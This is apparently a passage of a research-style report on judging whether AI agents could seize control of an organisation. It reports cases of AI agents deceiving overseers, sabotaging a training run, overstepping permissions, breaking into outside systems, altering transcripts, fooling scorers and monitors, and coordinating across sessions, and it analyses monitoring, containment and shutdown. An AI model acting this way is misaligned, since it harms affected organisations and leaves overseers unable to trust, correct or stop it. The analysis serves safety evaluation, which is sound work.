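The claim that a failed test alone is not strong evidence that a model lacks an ability seems to go too far in some cases. It is right when a model narrowly fails after a week of elicitation. But if skilled teams have spent months equipping an agent and it still can't complete the first steps of a plan, it is reasonable to think the agent is very unlikely to complete the whole plan. The remaining doubt is mostly about sandbagging and unforeseen routes, and evaluators can reduce it with other kinds of evidence but not remove it.

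METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows how to state such a result. METR judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It based this on an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months, and said it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. The wholesaler's directors could use a clean result similarly by approving one version of the agent, with a fixed set of permissions, for six months and testing again sooner if the version or permissions change.

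## Telling misbehaviour in tests apart from the ability to take over

An alarming test result can be as hard to interpret as a clean one, because the same headline can describe very different events. Suppose the wholesaler's directors read that an AI agent locked a finance director out of a company's accounts. If evaluators gave the agent the administrator password and told it to do this, the story shows only that the agent can change a login. If the agent was matching invoices, found the password in a shared file and locked the director out because they kept cancelling its payments, the story is evidence about the agent's propensity to misbehave. If the same thing happened at a real firm and nobody noticed for a week, the story also shows a lot about the firm's safeguards.

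Six questions help to separate such cases:

| Question | What the answer helps to establish |
|---|---|
| What had people told the model? | Whether it broke an instruction, followed one or had none to follow |
| What could it reach? | Opportunity, including access that somebody gave it by mistake |
| What was it pursuing? | Propensity, and what might make it stop |
| How far did it get? | Capability, judged against a defined outcome |
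| Did it hide its actions? | Willingness to deceive, and whether the records are complete |
| Who or what stopped it? | How much depended on safeguards and how much on luck |

METR has suggested similar questions for developers to answer after an incident. It would also ask whether copies of the model worked together and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

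A bad act in a staged test shows what a model was willing to do, but whether it could seize an organisation also depends on how far it got. It is also a mistake to dismiss a real break-in because the model was only trying to finish its task, since the damage matters whatever the motive.

### Staged sabotage and fraud

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) created fictional workplaces, used an AI auditor to run models through them, and kept adjusting the scenarios to find serious misbehaviour.

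In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. According to its background material, Gemini had objected that this would leave the model unable to say that it withdrew consent. The project lead had overruled Gemini and restricted its posting rights.

In the transcript Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Gemini reasoned that cancelling the training run would alert the team, and concluded: "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It put zeros in place of the data the run needed. The run finished normally without removing anything, and Gemini reported a success. It confessed only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

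Gemini knew that the decision was final, and it worked against its task rather than trying too hard to complete it. Its motive is therefore more worrying than those in most of the real incidents of 2026. But it already had permission to edit the project's files, swapping one of them took little skill, and a few direct questions exposed the deception. The transcript is good evidence that the model will sometimes deceive the people it works for, but almost no evidence that it could take control of Google DeepMind.

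Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in their 200 runs. Open interventions were much more common. Nine of the other models blocked or changed the work in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, but told the team. An agent that stops one of the wholesaler's payments and says so has exceeded its authority, but the finance director can correct it that morning.

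These rates are a poor way to rank models because Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have led other models to misbehave. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion of a test doesn't obviously explain its behaviour, though the numbers are small.

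The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a less targeted search, tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two Claude models often refused to do the work.

Another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios involved fraud. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a start-up. It sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and deleted the line that recorded the payment. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. A person directed all of this, so it is evidence about misuse.

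In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 found the fraud, passed details from the founder's files to the lawyer, and later warned investors even though the founder had told it to stop. This run matters more than the cover-up to an evaluator interested in control, because the agent decided for itself who should see the company's confidential records, even though many people would sympathise with it.

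### How often models seek power in routine work

A search for failures can't show how common they are. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tried to measure power-seeking during routine work. They defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task requires.

Azarm and colleagues put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them 2,800 maintenance tasks, in runs of ten. One task was to create an account that let an auditor read the system's logs. An agent that also gave itself unrestricted administrator rights would be seeking power. Across four versions of the test, the researchers varied whether they used the instructions to threaten to terminate a model that passed fewer than 70% of its checks, and whether they used them to warn that people would check for shortcuts.

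AI judges read the transcripts and tended to flag too much, so Azarm and colleagues corrected the results using human-labelled examples. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5% across models. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges caught every case. That is reassuring about blatant power-seeking, but the judges could still have missed subtler forms.

Even a 5% rate could matter in a busy office. If it applied to each task, an agent doing ten tasks a day would have about a 40% chance of taking at least one such action each day. Most of these actions would probably be something like gaining an unnecessary permission, which an IT manager could remove.

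The rates were probably low, despite the real break-ins of the same summer, because Azarm and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could finish without extra power and allowed at most 25 turns for each. Several of the agents that broke into real systems were stuck on tasks with no legitimate solution, and they worked for hours or days. METR had found in early 2026 that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the work or appear to have completed it.

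This is another reason for the wholesaler to include an impossible job in its tests, such as balancing a month's accounts after someone has removed a page of the bank statement. The finance director would want to know whether the agent reports the gap or invents the missing payments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what happened, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

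Each agent was clearly instructed to retrieve hidden text from a program by exploiting one specified flaw, and told that other methods would not count. But ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them discovered that they could exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Agents had already misused the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI had replaced it, erasing the messages. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within a day.

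The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of the exercises. They held back from submitting these answers because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and got full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the imagined scorer, and many came to hope that Hugging Face's systems held clues about it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

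About 700 agents took part. They ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers and obtained private code and database records, which was clearly unauthorised access under the stages set out earlier for the wholesaler. They also had some resources to draw on, since they were using a rented server that belonged to someone else. The break-in was very serious, but it fell well short of a seizure because Hugging Face's staff could still shut the agents out, and the published account describes no attempt to control the company's decisions, money or legal authority.

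Concealment is harder to judge. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering their own transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts, the recorded command was not the one that had run. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not people. But the agents altered records that human investigators later had to rely on, and more extensive changes might have been harder to find.

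The attack ended partly by luck. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped by early on 12 July, most of them at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

One finding that is particularly important for judging whether agents could take over an organisation is how well they worked together. A single agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. METR thinks the group achieved things that one long-running agent of similar ability probably could not. Most of the capability tests described so far used one agent at a time, so they may underestimate what many agents could do together.

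The other is how readily agents joined in. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Yet the attackers were only a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. An evaluator who tested isolated agents could easily conclude that this behaviour was rare. Many of the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part, and another that continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

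The investigators were less certain about the agents' motives than about what the agents did. The three of them had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't rerun the main model under different conditions, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. However, the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would ignore their written reasoning, and they discussed cheating in it quite openly, which makes their stated motives more believable.

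### Four break-ins by Claude models

After the break-ins during its misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anthropic could test its models' stated motives more directly. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the three cases found by July as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

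| Model | What it did | How it regarded its target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet analysed in the same depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Knew that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
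| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided that the internet was a replica, then realised it was real and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used a security firm's leaked login to enter its live database | Kept describing everything as simulated |

The prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits. Each model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempts to hide anything.

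Mythos 5 is the most troubling case. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted new evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but still went ahead in about 45%, much as before. Only telling it outright that the server was on the public internet reliably made it abandon its original approach. Believing it was in a simulation would therefore only partly excuse the model's behaviour, at best.

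Instructions also became less effective surprisingly quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it to stay within the task's scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The wholesaler's finance director gives the agent its instructions each morning, and by the afternoon the agent might have taken hundreds of actions since receiving them.

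The model could also mislead its overseers without hiding anything. A newer monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcript missed the attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

The package repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 of the machines that had installed it belonged to security firms checking new software. The session ran out of time while the model was preparing another package. The model's behaviour was reckless and harmful, but having a login to one firm's database falls far short of controlling the firm.

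In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The improvement is probably real, but the 30% figure is hard to interpret.

### Fake identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute's incident is the most relevant to influence over people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on seven models in July. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access. It didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

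Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. These were nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The rate for Mythos 5 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. The true uncertainty is greater because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

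The agent was trying to solve its challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to believe they couldn't do so within the rules, but AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since other agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed.

The maintainer rejected the code. Separately, the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour of the alert. The institute has found no evidence of resulting harm, but it says several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

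The Record reports that, according to the institute, neither OpenAI's incident nor Anthropic's involved deceiving people. One of the agents attacking Hugging Face did consider emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but it flagged this as possible social engineering and asked the other agents for their consent first. Mythos 5 showed less restraint. Its failure to sway a maintainer is some evidence that an alert stranger can resist this sort of pressure, but a finance director who has worked with an agent for months may be less suspicious of it than a maintainer is of an unknown contributor.

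An autonomous agent had already put cruder pressure on a maintainer outside testing. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer rejected the agent's contribution to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. This took very little technical skill, so an agent could do the same to a manager long before it could seize a company.

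### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Critics object to headlines such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, which suggest that agents abandoned their instructions to pursue their own goals. They say the agents were trying to do what people had asked. One reader, commenting on an essay about the Hugging Face attack, suggested that a system trying very hard to finish its task may simply find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever marks its work. McKerchar (2026), writing from a security company's point of view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, called OpenAI's breach more of a containment story than an attacker story.

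As far as anyone can tell, the objection is right about the motives. It also suggests a practical remedy, which is to make sure test systems are cut off from the internet. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended.

But a model with a narrow goal can still do a great deal of harm. Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, and the company's loss was the same whatever the model's goal was. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to be very aggressive about solving problems or, more precisely, about convincing people that they have solved them. At the wholesaler, an agent told to make the accounts balance might lock out a finance director who kept correcting its entries, even though it was not trying to run the company.

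In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents knowingly gave up their own chance of passing to help others cheat, so wanting to finish their own tasks does not fully explain what they did. One agent that still had a very large budget left concluded that its sacrifice was "rational". Agents that value a group's success over their own have less reason to stop when their own task ends.

METR's definition of a rogue deployment avoids part of this dispute because it depends on whether people knew about the agents and permitted what they were doing, not on the agents' motives. It seems sensible to use "rogue" in that sense and describe the motive separately.

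### Whether agents have made a bid for long-term power

In its study of early 2026, METR said it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It based this on real incidents, cheating in its own tests and information from the developers, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations. All the incidents it considered happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

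The statement, read strictly, still fits what investigators have published. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained a good deal of power. Investigators classified the reasons of 100 of them, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. But the agents seem to have wanted that power to cheat on a test that would end within days. Anthropic and the UK institute likewise traced their agents' behaviour to the exercises they had set.

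However, the statement is now less reassuring. The investigation at OpenAI covered events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own systems over the following days. The investigators also agreed not to assess whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse.

"Long-term" has also become harder to apply, because the project outlasted the individual agents without any of them needing a long-term plan. One agent passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and others left programs running that would report to the message board after their own runs had ended. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its methods.

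Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, is much more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which would begin with the AI company itself. She bases this on the number of agents and on their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment.

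Cotra presents "more than halfway" as a personal view, and nobody can measure the distance to a takeover well enough to check it. Her argument is strongest on propensity, because these agents cooperated on a scale that nobody had publicly documented before. It is weaker on the ability to keep control. The agents were not trying hard to hide from people, and they never had to hold on to Hugging Face's systems against a determined effort to remove them. When their access stopped working, some of those still running noted the error and decided to wait.

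If agents kept their access, or tried to extend it, when it could no longer affect anyone's score, that would be clear evidence against METR's statement. Investigators could look for this in the records from after 13 July.

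## Accounting for what limits a model in deployment

GPT-6.2 Astra completed the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs, but nobody was defending that network. The wholesaler's agent has a £5,000 payment limit, and the firm has an IT manager and a bank that can freeze the account. Evaluators estimate what the agent could do there by starting from its tested capability and adjusting for the setting. The adjustment can raise the estimate as well as lower it, because a deployed agent may also have internet access, months of time and colleagues who trust it.

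A limit should lower the estimate only if somebody has checked that it works and knows what would remove it.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, propose a way to describe the setting. They concentrate on it because researchers don't agree on which capabilities would let an AI system cause a loss of control, or how strong those capabilities would have to be. An organisation can decide today what to connect the system to. The scheme has three parts:

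- The **deployment context** is the job an AI system does and the place where it does it. Transcribing old documents for an army is a very different context from helping to choose the army's targets.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as an email account or the ability to run code.
- **Permissions** are the authorisations it has to use those affordances. A system might be able to open a social media site but have no permission to post there.

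Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm and the setting is so complex and fast-moving that one failure could quickly set off others. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research. The same model would therefore be in a high-stakes context in an AI developer's research department but not in the wholesaler's finance office.

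For each affordance, they recommend asking whether the job needs it, working out everything it would make possible, and then using permissions to restrict it. The wholesaler's agent needs email to chase invoices, but email also lets it write to the bank. The firm could allow the agent to email only customers and known suppliers.

Evaluators should also find out what enforces each permission. If the accounting software rejects payments above £5,000, the agent has to get past the software to make a larger one. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, it works only while the agent obeys them, so the propensity tests should cover it. Instructions can lose their effect quickly. Anthropic found that a reminder to Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within three turns.

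### Limits inside the organisation

The simplest way to check the agent's permissions and tools is to try to exceed them. An evaluator can log in with the agent's account and try to pay £5,001, open the payroll file and create a new user. A strong agent should then try the same in a replica. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to test their sandboxes in this way, with the model closely supervised and instructed to stop and report if it escapes. A permission stops being a limit when a manager widens it to clear a backlog, somebody leaves a password in a shared file, or the agent finds a flaw in the software. Stix and colleagues add that a very capable AI system might persuade poorly informed users to grant it more permissions.

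A computing budget limits how often an agent can retry and how many copies it can run. The evaluator should find every account that can start paid computing, deliberately exceed each cap, and check whether the work stops or only an email goes out. 80,000 Hours describes how Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular AI model, found that the account had run out of credit, and went online to find a free model instead. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring found that an ordinary way of setting up cloud jobs could give an agent enough unmonitored computing to run about one copy of a leading model. Even an enforced budget may not prevent a break-in, since GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy so cheaply.

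Assessing monitoring requires two measurements: how much of the agent's activity the monitor reads, and how often it flags harmful activity in what it reads. Evaluators can measure the second by planting harmful transcripts among ordinary ones. 80,000 Hours explains that planted cases are especially useful where a company uses a model to monitor copies of itself, because they can reveal whether the monitor fails to flag harmful activity by those copies. This works only if the monitor can't tell the planted cases from real ones.

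In July, OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a few internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, though, the model had tried without good reason to get into other employees' computers, which the wholesaler might not consider minor. Uuk and colleagues regard monitoring as necessary but insufficient against the most severe outcomes, because people might be unable to detect or recover from them.

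How much human approval limits a model depends on how carefully people check what they approve. An evaluator can mix 30 improper payment requests with genuine ones and count how many the finance director signs. If the director catches 27, approval stops about 90% of improper requests, but an agent that can make ten independent requests would still get at least one through about 65% of the time. Anthropic found careless review among its own staff, who had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the flaws stayed in training longer than they should have. Approval also does little to limit an agent that prepares the only evidence the approver sees.

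Alerts limit a model only if security staff respond to them. The best check is an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday that measures the time from the alert until the agent can no longer act. Frequent false alarms or staff cuts can remove this limit. An agent that holds the administrator accounts may also be able to lock out the people who are supposed to stop it.

### Limits outside the organisation

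Banks and cloud providers check the identity of new customers, which limits an agent's ability to open accounts. With a provider's consent, evaluators could have an agent apply for an account in a test system, ask the provider's staff to review the application, and record where it fails. The limit no longer applies if a person lends the agent their name, knowingly or not, or if the agent works at a firm that already has the accounts.

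An agent that doesn't have a copy of its own weights also depends on the company that hosts its model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require such companies, among others, to secure the systems they control. A host that watches for misuse could stop an agent that the bank had not noticed.

Legal authority depends mostly on paperwork. A solicitor can list every document that would let somebody new act for the wholesaler, and a director can ask the bank what proof it would want before freezing the account. An agent would no longer be limited by its lack of legal authority if it had genuine signatures or a person willing to hold office on its behalf. Legal authority can also be slow to use. A court order might take weeks, and an agent with access to the accounts could do a lot of damage in an afternoon.

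The last limit is that an agent depends on people to run power stations and replace broken servers. It can't keep going for long without them, but they can help it without knowing, because a data centre supplies electricity to any customer that pays. This dependence therefore stops an agent only if somebody knows which machines to switch off and has the right to do so. The wholesaler can practise a shutdown by switching off the agent's server and closing its account with the AI developer, then checking whether anything is still running. A shutdown would be much harder if the agent had copies with several hosts in different countries.

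### How the limits affect a 20-step plan

Suppose an agent needs to complete 20 steps to take lasting control of the wholesaler, and it gets each one right 95% of the time. If any failure ends the plan, the agent succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Monitoring further limits what an agent can do. A monitor that reads a tenth of the agent's activity and flags half of the harmful steps it reads has a 5% chance of catching each harmful step. If a plan has 20 harmful steps, the agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, and all these chances are independent, the agent completes the plan unnoticed about 13% of the time (0.95²⁰ × 0.95²⁰).

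The figures are invented, but they make it possible to see how much the answer depends on the other assumptions:

| Change to the 13% case | Chance of succeeding unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The agent gets one retry after each unnoticed failure | 33% |
| It gets the same retry, but staff notice half of all failures | 21% |
| Ten independent agents try, and catching one does not expose the others | 75% that at least one succeeds |
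| Ten agents try in step with one another, and catching one stops them all | 0.25% |
| The monitor reads everything that one agent in ten does, and nothing that the others do | 32% |
| As in the previous row, and the agent never fails a step at 95% of firms but always fails at the rest | 86% |

An agent that can retry is limited much more by detection than by its own mistakes. Without monitoring, one retry per step would raise the agent's chance of success from 36% to 95%. With monitoring, its chance would be only about 34%, even with unlimited retries, because each retry gives somebody another chance to notice.

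Running many agents greatly raises the chance of success if staff treat each discovery as a separate problem, but sharply lowers it if one discovery leads them to stop every agent. Evaluators should find out how the organisation would respond. The calculation also leaves out cooperation, and ten agents working together could be more effective than ten working separately.

The last two rows involve correlated errors. The monitor still notices 5% of steps on average and the agent still gets 95% right, but the chance of success rises from 13% to 86% because a monitor that never reads an agent's work misses all 20 of its steps. To estimate the risk, evaluators therefore need to know whether the failures and the detections happen in the same places, as well as the averages for single steps.

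### What developers added in late 2026

After their models broke into outside systems, OpenAI and Anthropic added limits that mostly concern containment and detection.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and use of a model with tools. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

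In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives details. During research, OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its leading models without internet access, inside three layers of isolation, and monitors all of their output. A system called Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room breaks down, output halts.

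Thirty-five seconds is fast, but it covers only the time after somebody gives the order. On 20 September, a research agent used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. An agent that acts every 30 seconds can take 300 actions in that time. Control Room would shorten the last part of such a delay, but people would still need to decide that the alarm was real.

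OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack its own containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI was right to look for these weaknesses, but the results are also a reason not to assume that any "offline" environment is isolated.

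Containment is weaker once OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. It requires a safety review before a model moves to this stage, and then relies more on alignment, automated checks and monitoring. The model most resembles the wholesaler's agent at this stage, because it has a real job inside a real organisation. The isolation used in training is therefore little evidence of whether an agent could seize control once deployed this way.

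In its August account, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence in its cybersecurity tests, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had already begun a wider security effort in April, which cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

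Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check a sandbox's isolation before every evaluation and to make sure that each task is possible. When it searched the transcripts of its own recent tests, it found no escapes from its sandbox software, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had used. None led to a break-in elsewhere. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading agents. This still leaves some uses unmonitored, and reviewing transcripts afterwards can help staff repair damage but can't prevent it.

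Both companies were describing their own safeguards, so an outside evaluator should ask to run a stop drill and plant some test cases before relying on these figures.

### How access widens

Many agents work with few of these limits. According to 80,000 Hours, most people who use agents at technology companies let them inherit all of the user's permissions and act without asking. Some agents inside AI companies could therefore do anything a research scientist there could. Model weights were an exception at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people had to approve access. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and there was no sign of one at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

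The METR researcher inside Anthropic still expected the company to catch a misbehaving Claude within a few days, or weeks at most, because achieving anything serious would take so many actions. Staff could then undo most of what it had done. Like the reasoning about the 20-step plan, this holds if each action carries a separate chance of discovery, but not if the agent finds a gap in monitoring. The researcher had found such gaps, including a simple way to make an agent's traffic much less likely to be monitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day.

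Stix and colleagues expect organisations to keep giving agents more access, even if they start out careful, because an agent with more permissions is more useful and competitors will grant those permissions too. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would consider serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, but more likely if models routinely did large technical jobs with little oversight.

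At the wholesaler, approving the agent's requests might take the finance director an hour a day. Turning off the approvals would save about 250 hours a year. The director would notice that benefit immediately but wouldn't see the added risk until something went wrong. The same is true of raising the £5,000 limit, or of cutting a monitoring system that adds a fifth to the computing bill.

Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing the deployment context, affordances and permissions at set intervals, and whenever the risk changes. The wholesaler could give every extra permission an expiry date. If nobody had repeated the tests by then, the agent would go back to its old limits.

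## Reaching a judgement of risk and having it checked

Once testing is over, the wholesaler's directors have several separate findings. The agent can probably break into the firm's network, it once used a password it should not have used, and the bank would probably freeze the account within a day. The directors must decide from these findings whether to keep using the agent. They also need some reason to trust whoever judges the risk.

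### Combining capability, propensity and opportunity

An agent takes over the firm only if it tries, has the necessary skill and gets past the safeguards. Suppose the directors estimate a 2% chance that it tries in the next year, a 30% chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody interfered, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying the three gives 0.12%, or about one in 830.

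This calculation understates the risk if a more skilled agent is also better at avoiding safeguards, which is likely. Suppose the directors are 90% sure that the agent is weak, with a 5% chance of succeeding unhindered and a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards. If it is strong, both chances are 80%. Each chance averages 12.5% across the two possibilities, and multiplying the averages gives a 1.6% chance that an attempt works. The correct figure is 6.6%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the agent is strong. Evaluators should therefore calculate the chance that an attempt works for each plausible type of agent, then average the results.

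Evaluators rarely have figures good enough for this. More often, they try to show that one necessary condition for a takeover is missing. If an agent clearly lacks the skill to take over, its motives matter much less for now. Two detailed judgements from 2026, one by METR and one by Anthropic, rely heavily on this reasoning.

### METR's judgement of four AI developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company what could be published, and then wrote the public report. METR assessed companies instead of single models so that it could repeat the exercise periodically, whether or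 not a release was imminent.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to capability, propensity and opportunity. On means, agents were strong at software engineering but weaker at judgement and stealth. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and METR's researcher had fooled some of it.

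To assess motive, METR plotted real incidents by overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and deceptiveness, which is what it did to avoid detection. An agent at the wholesaler that used a colleague's password and reported it would score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness. One that invented the missing payments in a month's accounts might score low on overreach and high on deceptiveness. The distinction is useful because the finance director can correct the first agent that morning but may never find out what the second did.

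METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust. They could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Both of those limits depend on the company already looking. A small deployment that nobody suspects doesn't have to survive an investigation, so the conclusion is less reassuring about a company that doesn't follow up odd events. METR also wrote "plausibly" without estimating how many such deployments to expect in a year, and a reader can't work that out from the published conclusion.

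METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came four months after the assessment period. It fits the judgement that agents could start something unauthorised, but it is a poor test of the judgement about robustness, because the agents in the attack made little effort to hide from people or keep what they had taken.

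### What the four companies could withhold

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies got a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies could also limit what the public learned by leaving the exercise. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR saying so. This "silent exit" makes the list of participants hard to interpret. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings looked bad, readers would still have seen a report on four companies, with no sign that another had taken part.

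Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective call, so some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said it made some of these choices partly because it needed good working relationships with the companies.

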